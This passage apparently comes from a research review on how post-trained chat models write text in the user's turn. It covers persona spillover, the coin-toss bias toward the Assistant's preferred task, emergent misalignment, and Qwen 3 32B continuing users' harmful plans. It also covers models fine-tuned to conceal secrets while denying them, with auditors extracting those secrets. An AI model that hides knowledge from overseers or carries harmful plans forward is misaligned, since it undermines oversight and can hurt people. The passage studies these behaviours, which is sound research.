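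Kang and colleagues found a similar problem in a travel-planning task, where the simulated user has a private list of preferences. In one example, the assistant opens by asking how the user is doing. The human and the base model both reply that they are well, thanks. The post-trained model answers the greeting and immediately asks for places with outdoor seating that are safe during the Covid pandemic. Post-trained simulators mentioned an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

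Putting all the relevant information in one message is a good habit for an assistant, so these results look like spillover. However, GPT-4o's public interface lets it write only in the assistant's turn, and the instructions to the open chat models suggest that they also played the user as an assistant task. Such a test measures how well the Assistant can act as someone else. If post-training has made the Assistant stable, it will do this badly even if the model would predict the user well after a marker that opens the user's turn.

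Kang and colleagues' study also suggests that post-trained models have learned more about users than is apparent when they play one. In the study's "tandem model", a base model writes several candidate messages and a post-trained model picks one without changing it. This combination kept most of the base model's diversity. In a dataset of service dialogues, its sequences of requests and answers were closer to real people's than those of either kind of model alone.

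A second set of UserLM runs gives a more direct sign that post-training changes how a model produces user text. The researchers trained user models from both the base and Instruct versions of the two Llama models. On PRISM, the models trained from Instruct versions reached a perplexity of 18.45 at 1 billion parameters and 27.25 at 8 billion, while those trained from base versions reached 10.33 and 7.42 when given an intent. At 8 billion parameters, the Instruct-based model kept to the user's role slightly more often (95.45% against 93.95%), but its messages scored 56.54% on the Pangram test, compared with 80.21% for the model trained from the base version.

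Training on user turns restored the user's role but not the user's style, even though each run had about a million examples. The most natural reading is that the Assistant's way of writing had spread to parameters also used to predict user text. The researchers' own explanation is the content of the data. They suspect that the synthetic text common in assistant training is far from the way people write. Such data could have the same effect even if the loss covered every token.

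### Questions written from an empty user turn

A more direct test is to give a chat model only the marker that opens the user's turn and see what it writes. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this method to produce training data. They gave Llama 3 Instruct the marker, let it write a request, and had it answer in a normal assistant turn. They repeated this with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions to produce 4 million requests with answers.

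The requests were useful enough to train other models. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 8B base model on Magpie data, and on some tasks it performed about as well as Meta's Instruct version. More than half of the requests that the 70-billion-parameter model wrote were for information, and most of the rest were for creative writing, advice, planning or help with mathematics.

Xu and colleagues say the method works even when developers mask the loss on the user's instructions, and suggest that models implicitly remember the instructions they have seen. A chat model that can write millions of usable questions can still produce user turns, so assistant-only training does not always severely damage this ability, at least for opening messages. It is harder to tell whether the predicted user had become more like the Assistant, because the researchers had Llama 3 8B Instruct rate the requests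 for quality, and a clear, complete request can score well without resembling what people type.

Much of this ability may come from remembered data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* applies the same technique to OLMo 2 13B and searches the released fine-tuning data for the closest match to each sample. When the prompt was only the marker that starts a document, the average similarity to the best match was 0.857, where 1 means identical in meaning. Adding the marker for the user's turn raised it to 0.892. Some samples were near copies of training examples, including the question. The model was much more likely to reproduce an example if the earlier training data contained similar ones. That earlier training computed the loss on every token, so the model may not have learned the copied questions from masked text.

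Reinforcement learning provides a cleaner case. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a reasoning model trained this way from the Qwen 2.5 base model. The researchers computed the probability of each of its 142,770 training questions before and after that training. Many became more likely, and the probability of some rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. For a 30-token question, that means perplexity would fall from 2.3 to 1.5. The update formula has no term for predicting the question, so such a change has to come through the shared parameters.

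The starting figure is already low for a whole question, so the base model had probably seen those questions, or many like them, before. The measurement also covers only questions from the training set, so it can't distinguish memory of particular questions from a general expectation that a user will pose a maths problem. If the model learned the general expectation, it must now assign less probability to other messages, such as those about recipes or rental contracts. Training would then have made it better at predicting users who ask maths questions but worse at predicting everyone else.

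In another sample from the same study, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct opens a user's turn with "Okay, so I need to figure out the value" of an expression, then starts to solve it. Real users seldom write like this, but models that reason before answering often do. But Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct has no separate reasoning stage, so the style could come from worked solutions in its earlier training data rather than from its Assistant persona.

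### Reactions to the Assistant's reply

Later user turns are harder to predict because the user is now responding to the assistant. Xu and colleagues noticed that their models, especially the smaller one, occasionally stopped playing the user after the first exchange, so they added a system prompt restating the role.

*Beyond the Assistant Turn* tests how well eleven open-weight chat models predict the user's turn: eight Qwen3.5 models, two gpt-oss models and GLM-4.7. Each model first answers a question from a benchmark. The software then adds the marker for the user's turn, and the same model writes what comes next. A separate language model judges whether the result is a "genuine follow-up", meaning it responds to specific content in the conversation. In blind checks, its verdicts matched human annotators' 90.5% of the time.

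With the temperature set to 0, so that the software always picks the most likely token, genuine follow-ups were very rare. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 41.6% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 96.8% for the largest, but none of the eight models wrote follow-ups to more than 1.0% of the problems. Pooled over five benchmarks, the three model families failed in different ways:

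| What the model wrote in the user's turn | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's earlier message again | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| The assistant's reply again | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Planning for an answer | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| A fragment or nothing | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Malformed text | 0.8% | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| A new task | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| A plausible follow-up | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

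In their failures, gpt-oss and GLM-4.7 seem to continue the Assistant's work in the user's turn. In one example, gpt-oss-120b opens the user's turn with the markers of its private reasoning channel and checks whether the answer it has just given meets the formatting rules. After writing a CV the user asked for, GLM-4.7 uses the user's turn to describe the thinking process behind it.

Qwen3.5 fails differently, by repeating a question that the user did write and that has none of the Assistant's traits. This repetition fits decay better, as do the fragments, but it could also come from training data in which nearly every conversation is one question and one answer, so that a user marker is almost always followed by a question rather than a reaction. The study can't show how much of the problem post-training introduced, because it doesn't compare base models, which also often repeat themselves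 when the software always picks the most likely token.

Results at temperature 0 also misrepresent what a model predicts. Sampling at temperature 1 follows the model's actual probabilities, so the share of samples that are follow-ups estimates the probability the model gives them. On GSM8K, this share was 22.0% for Qwen3.5-27B, which had written none at temperature 0. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the largest Qwen3.5 model reached 43.7% and the smallest 27.7%. For the gpt-oss models, the share depended on the questions. The larger model stayed at 0.1% on GSM8K, while the smaller one reached 47% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

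A model can thus have learned how users react even though its most likely output is almost never a reaction. This also explains how a model can have good perplexity but produce poor samples. Suppose a model gives a 2% probability to starting a follow-up and 98% to repeating the question, but predicts the wording of a follow-up well once one has begun. On a 50-token follow-up from a real person, the low probability of starting one adds 3.9 nats to the total loss, or 0.078 per token. This raises perplexity by only 8%, although 98% of the model's own samples would repeat the question.

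To check that the follow-up rate is a valid measure, the researchers cut off the last quarter of the assistant's reply, with a minimum cut of 25 tokens. A person would notice this and ask for the rest. On GSM8K, genuine follow-ups rose from 0.0% to 24.2% for gpt-oss-120b and from 1.0% to 55.0% for GLM-4.7, but stayed at zero for Qwen3.5-27B. In one case, GLM-4.7 generated a request to complete the answer. The ability to respond as a user therefore survived post-training in GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b, but a complete answer rarely triggers it.

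Another check added a question such as "What do you think?" to the end of the reply. On IFBench, this raised the follow-up rate of gpt-oss-120b from 1.3% to 25.7%. The wording of 99% of GLM-4.7's user turns changed, but its follow-up rate barely rose, from 4.7% to 5.0%. So the reply affects what GLM-4.7 writes in the user's turn, even though it rarely writes as a user.

Benchmark questions are also an unnatural setting, because someone who has just received the correct answer to a maths problem has little reason to write again. When the researchers used real conversations about health and other topics, with the person's last message removed, follow-up rates ranged from 19% to 48%. A model that writes poor user turns after exam questions may therefore write better ones in other settings.

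Results also vary in informal samples from two other chat models. One of them, Qwen 3 32B, can continue a user's message in a childlike voice or in simplified English, though its continuations seem slightly tidier than the opening. In the middle of a user's message, it also tends to drift into the style of its own reasoning, including "Hmm", but without the tags that normally enclose that reasoning. If the message begins by describing a harmful plan, the model usually continues it, far more readily than it does in the assistant's turn. Occasionally it recasts the plan as curiosity or has the user add a disclaimer. Most of this fits separation, with some of the Assistant's style and perhaps a little of its caution carrying over into the user's turn. The effect is much weaker than in the coin-toss result, where the outcome the user reports seems to depend on the Assistant's preferences.

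Gemma 4 31B did far worse. It either repeated a single word endlessly, as decay would predict, or switched to a standard offer of help partway through the user's turn, as spillover would. This handful of samples, with no base model for comparison, can't show how common either failure is, but it does make it unlikely that one hypothesis fits every chat model.

### Fine-tuning on assistant turns alone

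One experiment in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* is the closest published result to a direct test of how training on replies affects a model's predictions of the user's turn. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B to collaborate better over several turns, following a recipe called CollabLLM. They expanded 200 difficult maths problems into about 5,000 example conversations of roughly five turns each. They trained one copy of the model on these with supervised fine-tuning, applying loss to the assistant's turns only. They trained another with reinforcement learning, rewarding replies for how well the simulated conversation went afterwards.

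| | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 62.9% | 40.3% | 67.4% |
| Follow-ups, IFBench | 1.0% | 48.0% | 10.0% |
| Follow-ups, graduate-level science | 2.0% | 46.0% | 9.1% |
| Follow-ups, health conversations | 36.7% | 54.4% | 46.5% |
| Follow-ups, other conversations | 19.4% | 45.2% | 29.0% |

After one pass through about 5,000 conversations, with every user token masked from the loss, the model's predicted user turns on IFBench reacted to the Assistant's answer about half the time, up from almost never. The training data had no overlap with the test questions, so the model can't have memorised the follow-ups. This is strong evidence that training can change the predicted user even with no loss on user tokens.

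The change is also an apparent improvement, which none of the simple hypotheses predicts. Spillover could still be the cause, because a collaborative assistant asks questions and refers back to what the other person said. If those habits spread to the user's turn, the judge would count many of the resulting messages as genuine follow-ups. The published rates don't show whether the new turns sound like a person or like an assistant that has learned to ask for clarification. Readers who didn't know which role had produced each message could help settle this.

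Another possible explanation is that the training conversations contained user turns that responded to earlier replies. The loss skipped those turns, but the model had to use them to predict the next reply, and the gradient flowed back through them. The model could therefore have learned that a user marker in the middle of a conversation introduces a reaction. If so, the mask would matter less than the presence of several turns, and training on single exchanges with the same mask would not have had the same effect.

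Supervised fine-tuning might also have disrupted the model's tendency to copy the question. It did disrupt other abilities, as the steep fall in maths accuracy shows. But disruption is unlikely to fully explain the higher follow-up rate, because reinforcement learning also raised that rate on all four tests while accuracy improved slightly.

The experiment had no run with loss on the user's turns, so it is unclear how much more the model would have changed if it had been trained on those turns too. It also had no run with the same mask on single-turn conversations. If the follow-up rate stayed near zero in that run, the change in Qwen3.5-2B would be due to the multi-turn data and would be weak evidence about what masking does by itself.

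## Assistant preferences in text outside its turn

A model can write a fluent user turn and still bias the events in it toward what the Assistant would prefer. This would be agentic spillover, and neither perplexity nor the rate of plausible follow-ups would detect it. The best-known evidence for it is a coin toss that Marks and colleagues describe in their essay on the persona selection model.

### A coin toss in the user's turn

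The prompt is a user's message asking for one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means working out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means a seriously harmful task. The message breaks off as the user reports the result, after the words "it came up". The next word belongs to the user and reports an event that neither speaker controls.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads", the harmless outcome, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time, so "heads" made up about 99% of those two answers.

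A model might favour the word "heads" whatever the tasks are, so Marks and colleagues built fifty versions of the prompt. They paired each of five tasks Claude most prefers with each of five it least prefers, according to Anthropic's own tests, and used every pair twice, with the preferred task once on heads and once on tails. A model that always gives heads 60% would give the preferred outcome 60% in half of the prompts and 40% in the other half, which averages to 50%. Claude gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability than that, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

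The base model didn't show the same bias toward the harmless result, so something in post-training changed the prediction. Without that comparison, the bias could have come from ordinary text, since people who write about coin tosses don't always describe fair ones. But all five of the tasks that Claude least prefers are also harmful, so the bias could reflect either a preference between tasks or a general avoidance of harmful content.

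### The same bias in open models

Nguyen repeated the experiment on Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with ten harmless and ten harmful tasks. Each pair of tasks appeared in four versions, which varied the order of the tasks and which side of the coin was assigned to each, making 400 prompts. The score is the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, counting only heads and tails. It is 0 for a fair coin and 1 for a coin that always gives the Assistant the harmless task. Claude's answer to the dice prompt would score 0.98.

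Base models showed almost no bias, apart from a mild one in the largest Qwen. Most chat models favoured the harmless outcome, by 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.58 for Gemma 3 27B. In the largest pair of base and chat models, the chat model's bias was almost the same size as Claude's. The bias generally grew with model size, but Gemma 3 4B slightly favoured the harmful outcome, and Qwen 2.5 14B had a larger bias than Qwen 2.5 32B (0.66 against 0.58). The chat template's special tokens did not consistently strengthen the bias, so they are unlikely to be its source.

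To check whether the bias follows the Assistant's preferences, Nguyen showed six of the chat models each pair of tasks and asked which one they would rather do. The Assistant always chose the harmless task, so Nguyen looked at how strongly it preferred that task. Harmful tasks that the Assistant rejected more strongly also tended to produce a larger bias in the coin toss. Across the ten harmful tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.86 in individual models and was 0.62 in the pooled data. This fits the Assistant's preference having spread to the user's turn. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the Assistant rejects the most harmful tasks most firmly and the models also avoid those tasks most strongly in any text.

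Nguyen also tested models with emergent misalignment, meaning they had become broadly malicious after training on narrow bad behaviour. Other researchers had fine-tuned these models on Assistant replies that gave bad medical advice, encouraged dangerous sports or recommended risky investments. In Llama 3.1 8B, the medical training removed the bias, and the other two reversed it, to −0.14 and −0.17. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the sports and investment training left a bias of only 0.11. Even add-on modules that change the model's activations along only a single direction removed about half of Qwen's bias.

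That training data contained ordinary, harmless user requests and no coin tosses, so it gave the model no direct evidence that users report different results. Training on the Assistant's replies alone still changed a specific prediction about what the user would say, which is good evidence for spillover. It also counts against the idea that the bias comes from what the model learned about users by reading their messages as context. Nguyen adds that safety training contains many harmful requests, so a model that learned about users from it should expect more harmful messages, but the observed bias is in the opposite direction.

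OLMo 3.1 Instruct acquired its bias during DPO on chat preferences, but the base model may have contributed to it. Nguyen used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token. In the base model, the bias reached 0.31 in the later layers, but the final layers reduced it to 0.10. Supervised fine-tuning largely erased the bias in the middle of the network. After DPO, it reached about 0.60 and was still 0.40 in the output. The model therefore had a weak preference for the harmless outcome before any chat training, although it hardly affected the output.

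None of these experiments varies the loss mask, so they can't show whether the bias depends on it. Outsiders can't compare training stages for Claude the way Nguyen did for OLMo, because Anthropic has not published Claude's training recipe.

### Text without a chat format

If a chat model had aims of its own, they might also show up in other kinds of text. Marks and colleagues have seldom seen this happen. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, the model closed a quotation mark and continued with the metadata of a programming notebook instead of writing a poem, as if the request had been a line in a file. A base model might well do the same.

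They count this as evidence against the strong shoggoth view, on which the model has such aims. The evidence is limited because it consists of a general impression and one printed example. There is also little in a notebook's metadata for a model to have preferences about. Even a model with strong preferences about harmful tasks could continue neutral documents exactly as its base model does, so only documents that bear on its preferences are informative.

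The result was different when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of an extremely dangerous set of instructions, again without chat formatting. The model changed the subject every time and never added another step. The researchers report that post-trained models in general strongly resist writing certain kinds of very harmful content, whoever the supposed author is. Results can differ with other models or milder content. For example, Qwen 3 32B continued users' harmful plans.

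Even in the Assistant's own turn, the kind of text the model produces depends partly on the wider context, not just the role marker. When a user's entire message was the placeholder "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python script. It apparently treated the conversation as part of a program that sends messages to a chatbot.

### Competing explanations

Marks and colleagues list three explanations for the coin toss and the avoidance of harmful instructions. The first, the shoggoth view, is that the model itself has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, and these affect whatever it writes. The second is that post-training has taught the model to predict stories in which events tend to go the way the Assistant would like, much as a reader of romances expects the couple to end up together. This explanation does not attribute preferences to the model.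 The third is persona leakage, in which the Assistant's traits spread to other text.

Leakage is the simplest of these explanations, but the coin toss makes it harder to apply. A user with the Assistant's values might hope for heads, but that wouldn't affect how the coin lands. For leakage to apply, the user would have to misreport the toss, or the model would have to treat the outcome as the user's choice.

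The whole Assistant character taking over the user's turn also can't easily explain the effect. Suppose the model mixes two voices, an ordinary user who reports each result half the time and an Assistant who always reports the harmless one. If the Assistant has weight w, the harmless result has probability w + (1 − w)/2, and the bias equals w. A bias of 0.58 would then require the Assistant to have 58% of the weight in the user's turn, and more if it sometimes reported the harmful result. With that much weight, the Assistant's tone should be obvious in the user's other sentences, whereas leakage of a single preference wouldn't require any change in tone.

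A fourth explanation requires no preference about the Assistant's work. Marks and colleagues compare some effects of safety training to a content filter on an otherwise neutral simulation. Such a filter would directly explain why the model abandons dangerous instructions. It would explain the coin toss only if it also made "tails" less likely in advance because harmful text might follow. That is a stronger assumption, since the Assistant could still refuse the task after tails came up.

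In the forum discussion of the essay, RogerDearnaley, an AI engineer who writes about alignment, proposed that post-training has two separate effects. It makes the Assistant the default character after the marker that opens its turn, and defines that character in much more detail. It also creates an "authorial bias", which shifts all characters toward the behaviour that training encouraged. An earlier post, *Goodbye, Shoggoth*, had compared this bias to a puppeteer moving figures on a stage, and RogerDearnaley took the coin toss as proof that the bias exists.

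This division is useful because the first effect is a mild form of privilege, while the second is close to dominance. But "proof" is too strong a word, because the coin toss shows a bias in the output, not whether a separate process in the model causes it. In a forum exchange about the metaphor, one participant remarked that the puppeteer might be another name for a change in which characters the model tends to produce.

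*Clement Dumas's Shortform* suggests that Claude's persona steers the text toward the outcome it prefers, even outside its own turn. Dumas compares this to stories by base models in which a character produces a magic book, declares that its contents will come true, and writes in it. The character's words influence the rest of the story because they become part of the context. Dumas notes that the context creates the story's character, whereas training creates Claude's. Another difference is that the Assistant has written nothing when the coin lands, so any influence it has must already be in the model's parameters or in the computation over the user's message.

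One commenter objected more broadly that, for most of the essay's examples, one could have told an equally plausible story if the results had come out the other way, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance. Marks replied with an example where the opposite result would have been hard to explain. Training a model to use outdated names for birds made it answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. The commenter agreed that this example was harder to dismiss. The objection still applies to the coin toss, which three incompatible views can all explain afterwards. Marks and colleagues say that such observations give little evidence for one view over another.

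Another commenter doubted that the question will stay meaningful, arguing that heavy reinforcement learning makes the model so unlike a text predictor that one can no longer distinguish the model from the Assistant. Nguyen describes a similar possibility, in which preferences enter the predictive machinery and one can no longer separate the character from the predictor. Nguyen's results fit both this possibility and the alternative, in which the predictor remains neutral and the character has gained influence beyond its own turns.

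### Tests that could separate them

The explanations predict different results when the experiment changes who tosses the coin and what depends on it. Nguyen leaves a toss between third parties to future work. In one test, a narrator could report a toss that decides whether a stranger will do a harmless or a harmful job, with no AI in the scene. In a second, the user could openly hope for the harmful task. A third could use two harmless tasks, one of which the Assistant clearly prefers.

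| Test | The model has the preference | Stories go the Assistant's way | The preference leaks into characters | A filter avoids harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator reports a toss between strangers | Bias, unless the preference covers only the model's own tasks | Bias, if the Assistant would care about the result | Little bias | Bias |
| User hopes for the harmful task | Bias | Bias | Less bias | Bias |
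| Both tasks harmless, one preferred | Bias | Bias | Bias | No bias |

The test with two harmless tasks is the easiest to run and would remove the main confusion in the existing experiments. If the bias disappeared, most talk of the Assistant's wishes would be unnecessary. Each test also needs the base model as a control, because characters' hopes affect coin flips in fiction. For example, a character who wants tails may get heads for dramatic effect.

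A model with its own preferences and a model that predicts favourable stories give nearly the same results in the table. A context that makes a favourable outcome unlikely, such as a chapter from a tragedy in which everything goes wrong for the AI, might distinguish them. A story predictor should follow the genre, whereas a model with its own preference should still lean toward a harmless outcome. This test wouldn't be decisive, because post-training might have taught the model to expect happy endings even in tragedies.

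Nguyen suggests training models to play distinct characters other than the usual Assistant, and checking whether the bias follows the new character's preferences. Resemblance between characters may also matter. *Story Imprinting* reports that the default Assistant, personas set up by a system prompt, and base models that take on a persona from a few examples all tend to absorb traits from similar story characters. If traits move between characters because the characters are alike, the coin-toss bias should be stronger when the coin-tosser is a polite research assistant than when it is a smuggler. This would be evidence of leakage through shared traits, which can happen even in a model that has no privileged character.

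### Secrets in the user's turn

Some behaviour that developers train into the Assistant seems to appear mostly in the Assistant's own turn. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to use a piece of information while denying or concealing it, then tried to extract it. One of their methods has the model write the user's side of the conversation. This method comes from an earlier audit of a model with a concealed objective, in which researchers suspected that the model kept secrets mainly when writing as the Assistant.

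The models kept three kinds of secret. One set of Gemma 2 9B models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another set answered as if every user were female, or every user were male, but denied knowing the user's gender. A Llama 3.3 70B model followed an encoded instruction in the user's message without revealing the instruction.

The researchers sampled the user's turn by writing a short exchange in which the user asks for the secret and the Assistant declines but invites a guess. They then started the next user message with "Yes, it's:" and had the model finish it. They used a smaller model, the auditor, to guess the secret from the result. For comparison, they also had the model continue an Assistant reply that began with "My secret is:".

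| What the auditor read | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant's ordinary reply | 1.1% | 13.4% | 50.5% |
| Also a completed user message | 7.2% | 96.8% | 97.7% |
| Also a completed Assistant reply | 4.3% | 95.9% | 95.5% |

The figures for the encoded instruction are similarity scores for the best of five guesses, and the other figures are percentages of correct guesses. For gender, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, the user's turn revealed the secret almost every time.

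The gender result is the most informative about the two roles. The user's gender appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model had to infer it during training from 500 examples in which the Assistant's answers fitted one gender. Yet it could then state that gender in the user's voice. The knowledge was available in both roles, but the denial was mostly absent from the user's turn.

But the user's voice added little to the effect of a leading opening. When the researchers started the Assistant's reply with similar words, the rate at which it revealed the secrets was only one to three points lower. Most of the concealment therefore depended on how the reply began. A model that has learned to open with a refusal may have no other safeguard once someone else has written the opening.

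The pattern was different for the secret word, which rarely came out in either role. Cywiński and colleagues explain that fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the English word. Asking for it in another language improved the results. The model's avoidance of the word seems to have spread to the user's turn, as one would expect when both turns use the same weights, but its habit of denying knowledge does not seem to have done so.

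These fine-tuning runs were brief, with a few hundred examples of concealment for the Gemma models and 5,000 for Llama, whereas the preference for harmless tasks comes from a much longer process. The comparison still suggests that spillover depends on what the model learns. Learning to avoid a word changes one token's probability, and that change can apply to any speaker. Denying a secret is a response to a direct question, which the predicted user asks rather than answers. So an auditor who finds that the user's turn lacks one of the Assistant's habits can't assume that it lacks the others.

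## Confidence and self-recognition in the Assistant's turn

A chat model may also treat the Assistant differently in how confidently it predicts text. G. and Lindsey measured this with the entropy of the model's next-token distribution,

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and pᵥ is the probability the model gives it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gives one token a probability of 99.7% and a second token the rest has an entropy of 0.02 nats. At 1.74 nats, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.7 equally likely tokens. Unlike perplexity, entropy doesn't depend on which token actually came next, so a model can have low entropy and still be wrong.

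### Entropy by speaker

G. and Lindsey ran conversations on thirty open-ended topics with five chat models. Each wrote the assistant's turns, and a small chat model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, wrote the user's. All five had clearly lower average entropy in the assistant's turns. In a separate measurement, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat output and 1.74 nats on web text with no chat template, and the two distributions hardly overlapped.

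These figures don't isolate the effect of the speaker. In the conversations, each model read its own words in the assistant's turns and another model's words in the user's turns, so role and authorship changed together. The web text differed from the chat output in author, format and subject matter.

The length of a turn may also affect its entropy. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) found that entropy often falls as a model generates more text, even in base models and even after a prompt of random characters. Short user messages may therefore have higher average entropy than long replies for reasons unrelated to who is speaking.

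### Own text and other models' text

To separate the effects of role and authorship, G. and Lindsey had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and four other chat models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answer the same twenty questions, such as what causes earthquakes. They then ran Llama on every answer formatted as an assistant's turn, as a user's turn and with no chat template. In each format, Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The assistant format lowered entropy further and produced the largest gap between Llama's own answers and the others.

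The Llama base model had nearly equal entropy on the same answers regardless of who wrote them, and the format made only a modest difference. This control is limited because the answers counted as Llama's own came from the chat model, so the base model was never given its own output. A later test on Olmo 3 did give a base model its own text and also found no advantage for that text.

G. and Lindsey repeated the test with each of the five models as the reader, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's result were due to Llama writing blander prose than the other four models, all five should have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers.

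The advantage grew with model size. G. and Lindsey tested two or three chat models in each of four size classes. At about 2 billion parameters, entropy was about the same on a model's own text as on other models' text, or slightly higher. At about 70 billion, it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on the model's own text. Persona experiments on small models could therefore miss the effect.

G. and Lindsey call this implicit self-recognition, but low entropy doesn't require a judgement about who wrote the text. A model's own answers contain words and phrases it was likely to choose, so they are familiar context for it. The measurements show that chat models process their own text differently, but not whether anything in the network represents the text as theirs.

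G. and Lindsey also show that the effect isn't limited to the Assistant. When a system prompt told all five models to be a pirate, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text, and the same happened with a scientist persona. They then had Llama write under one of eight personas and read the result under another. Entropy was lower when the two personas matched, and lowest when both were the default Assistant. This pattern was much weaker in the base model.

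The extra reduction for the default Assistant is the part that suggests persona privilege. The loss mask can't explain it directly, because the pirate also speaks in the assistant's turn. An assistant-only loss would score any pirate replies in a fine-tuning dataset exactly as it scores ordinary ones. The difference between the two characters more likely reflects how much of each the model saw in training, which fits G. and Lindsey's suggestion that familiarity contributes to low entropy.

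### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

The comparison most relevant to the loss mask uses Olmo 3 32B, whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. G. and Lindsey ran each checkpoint on its own answers and those of the five chat models, again in three formats. The table gives the entropy on a checkpoint's own text relative to the average for the other models' text.

| Checkpoint | Assistant's turn | User's turn | No chat template |
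|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

The first change is what one might expect from assistant-only loss, which Olmo 3's developers very likely used in fine-tuning. Under this loss, every scored token follows a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model's confidence in predicting replies can therefore come to depend on that marker, much as the toy model's assistant-specific weight affected only one role. This advantage would disappear when the same words appear under the user's marker.

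The second change, the spread of the effect to the user's turn and to plain text, doesn't follow from the mask. DPO also trains only on the Assistant's answers, including in the length-normalised version that *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes for OLMo 2. If training on one speaker's words tied the effect to that speaker's marker, DPO should have left it there or strengthened it.

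Shared parameters could carry the effect into the user's turn. But the two roles also shared parameters during supervised fine-tuning, which left the model's entropy on its own text in the user's turn above the average for other models' text. Something about DPO or the preference data must account for this change. G. and Lindsey suggest that training on preferences rather than predictive accuracy may generalise the effect beyond the assistant's turn. The squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe could also explain the reversal, because it concentrates probability on tokens that are already likely.

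The effect of reinforcement learning is also hard to explain by the mask. Like the earlier training, reinforcement learning updates the model only through the Assistant's tokens, but it widened the gap most outside the Assistant's turn.

Each checkpoint read its own answers, so the comparison can't separate changes in the model from changes in the text. DPO may have made Olmo's answers easier for any model to predict in any format. To check this, researchers could have every checkpoint read every other checkpoint's answers. If the fine-tuned checkpoint also had low entropy on the DPO checkpoint's text when placed in a user's turn, the change would be mainly in the writing.

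### Stages, data and training methods

It also matters which Olmo 3 models G. and Lindsey tested, but they don't specify. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes two main lines of Olmo 3 models at 32 billion parameters. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering. The Instruct models start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint but receive further supervised fine-tuning on ordinary replies. If the tested checkpoints came from the Think line and their answers included reasoning, those answers would look especially out of place in a user's turn. That could explain the higher entropy there after supervised fine-tuning, but not why DPO removed it.

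Research on the smaller Olmo 3 models shows how much the data can matter. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled sixteen answers to each prompt from 7-billion-parameter checkpoints and measured how much the answers differed in meaning (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*). The table shows the change in diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

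| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The first Instruct figure doesn't show that diversity partly recovered. The Instruct line starts from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of its diversity, and the extra round of supervised fine-tuning restored some of it. The two rounds of supervised fine-tuning therefore moved diversity in opposite directions, presumably with the same mask. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, which came from two teacher models for Think and from more varied sources for Instruct, but they note that retraining an already narrowed model may have its own effects.

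The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, though their training also updated the parameters through the model's answers alone. Training only on the Assistant's tokens is evidently not enough to make answers uniform, although these runs may have changed the model less than full post-training does.

Diversity among answers isn't the same as entropy while reading, so these results can't fill in the missing details of the 32B comparison. Entropy during generation also varies by training stage. On a story-writing task, Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor, which is the exponential of average entropy and can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. In OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B version, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%, so one family's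 checkpoints are a poor basis for a general rule about what each stage does.

Another line of research isolates the training method better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes tests in which researchers add a pattern that represents a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model and its fine-tuned version often answered yes, but no more often with an injection than without one. After DPO, false alarms fell to about zero, and the model still detected some injections.

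The researchers then retrained the fine-tuned checkpoint on 5,000 preference pairs in several ways. They scored each version by its rate of true detections minus its rate of false alarms:

| Training on the preference pairs | Score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

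DPO and supervised fine-tuning both trained on the chosen answers, so a difference in speaker can't explain why only DPO worked. DPO appears to have worked because it contrasts a better answer with a worse one. Removing any one subject area from the preference data left the ability in place.

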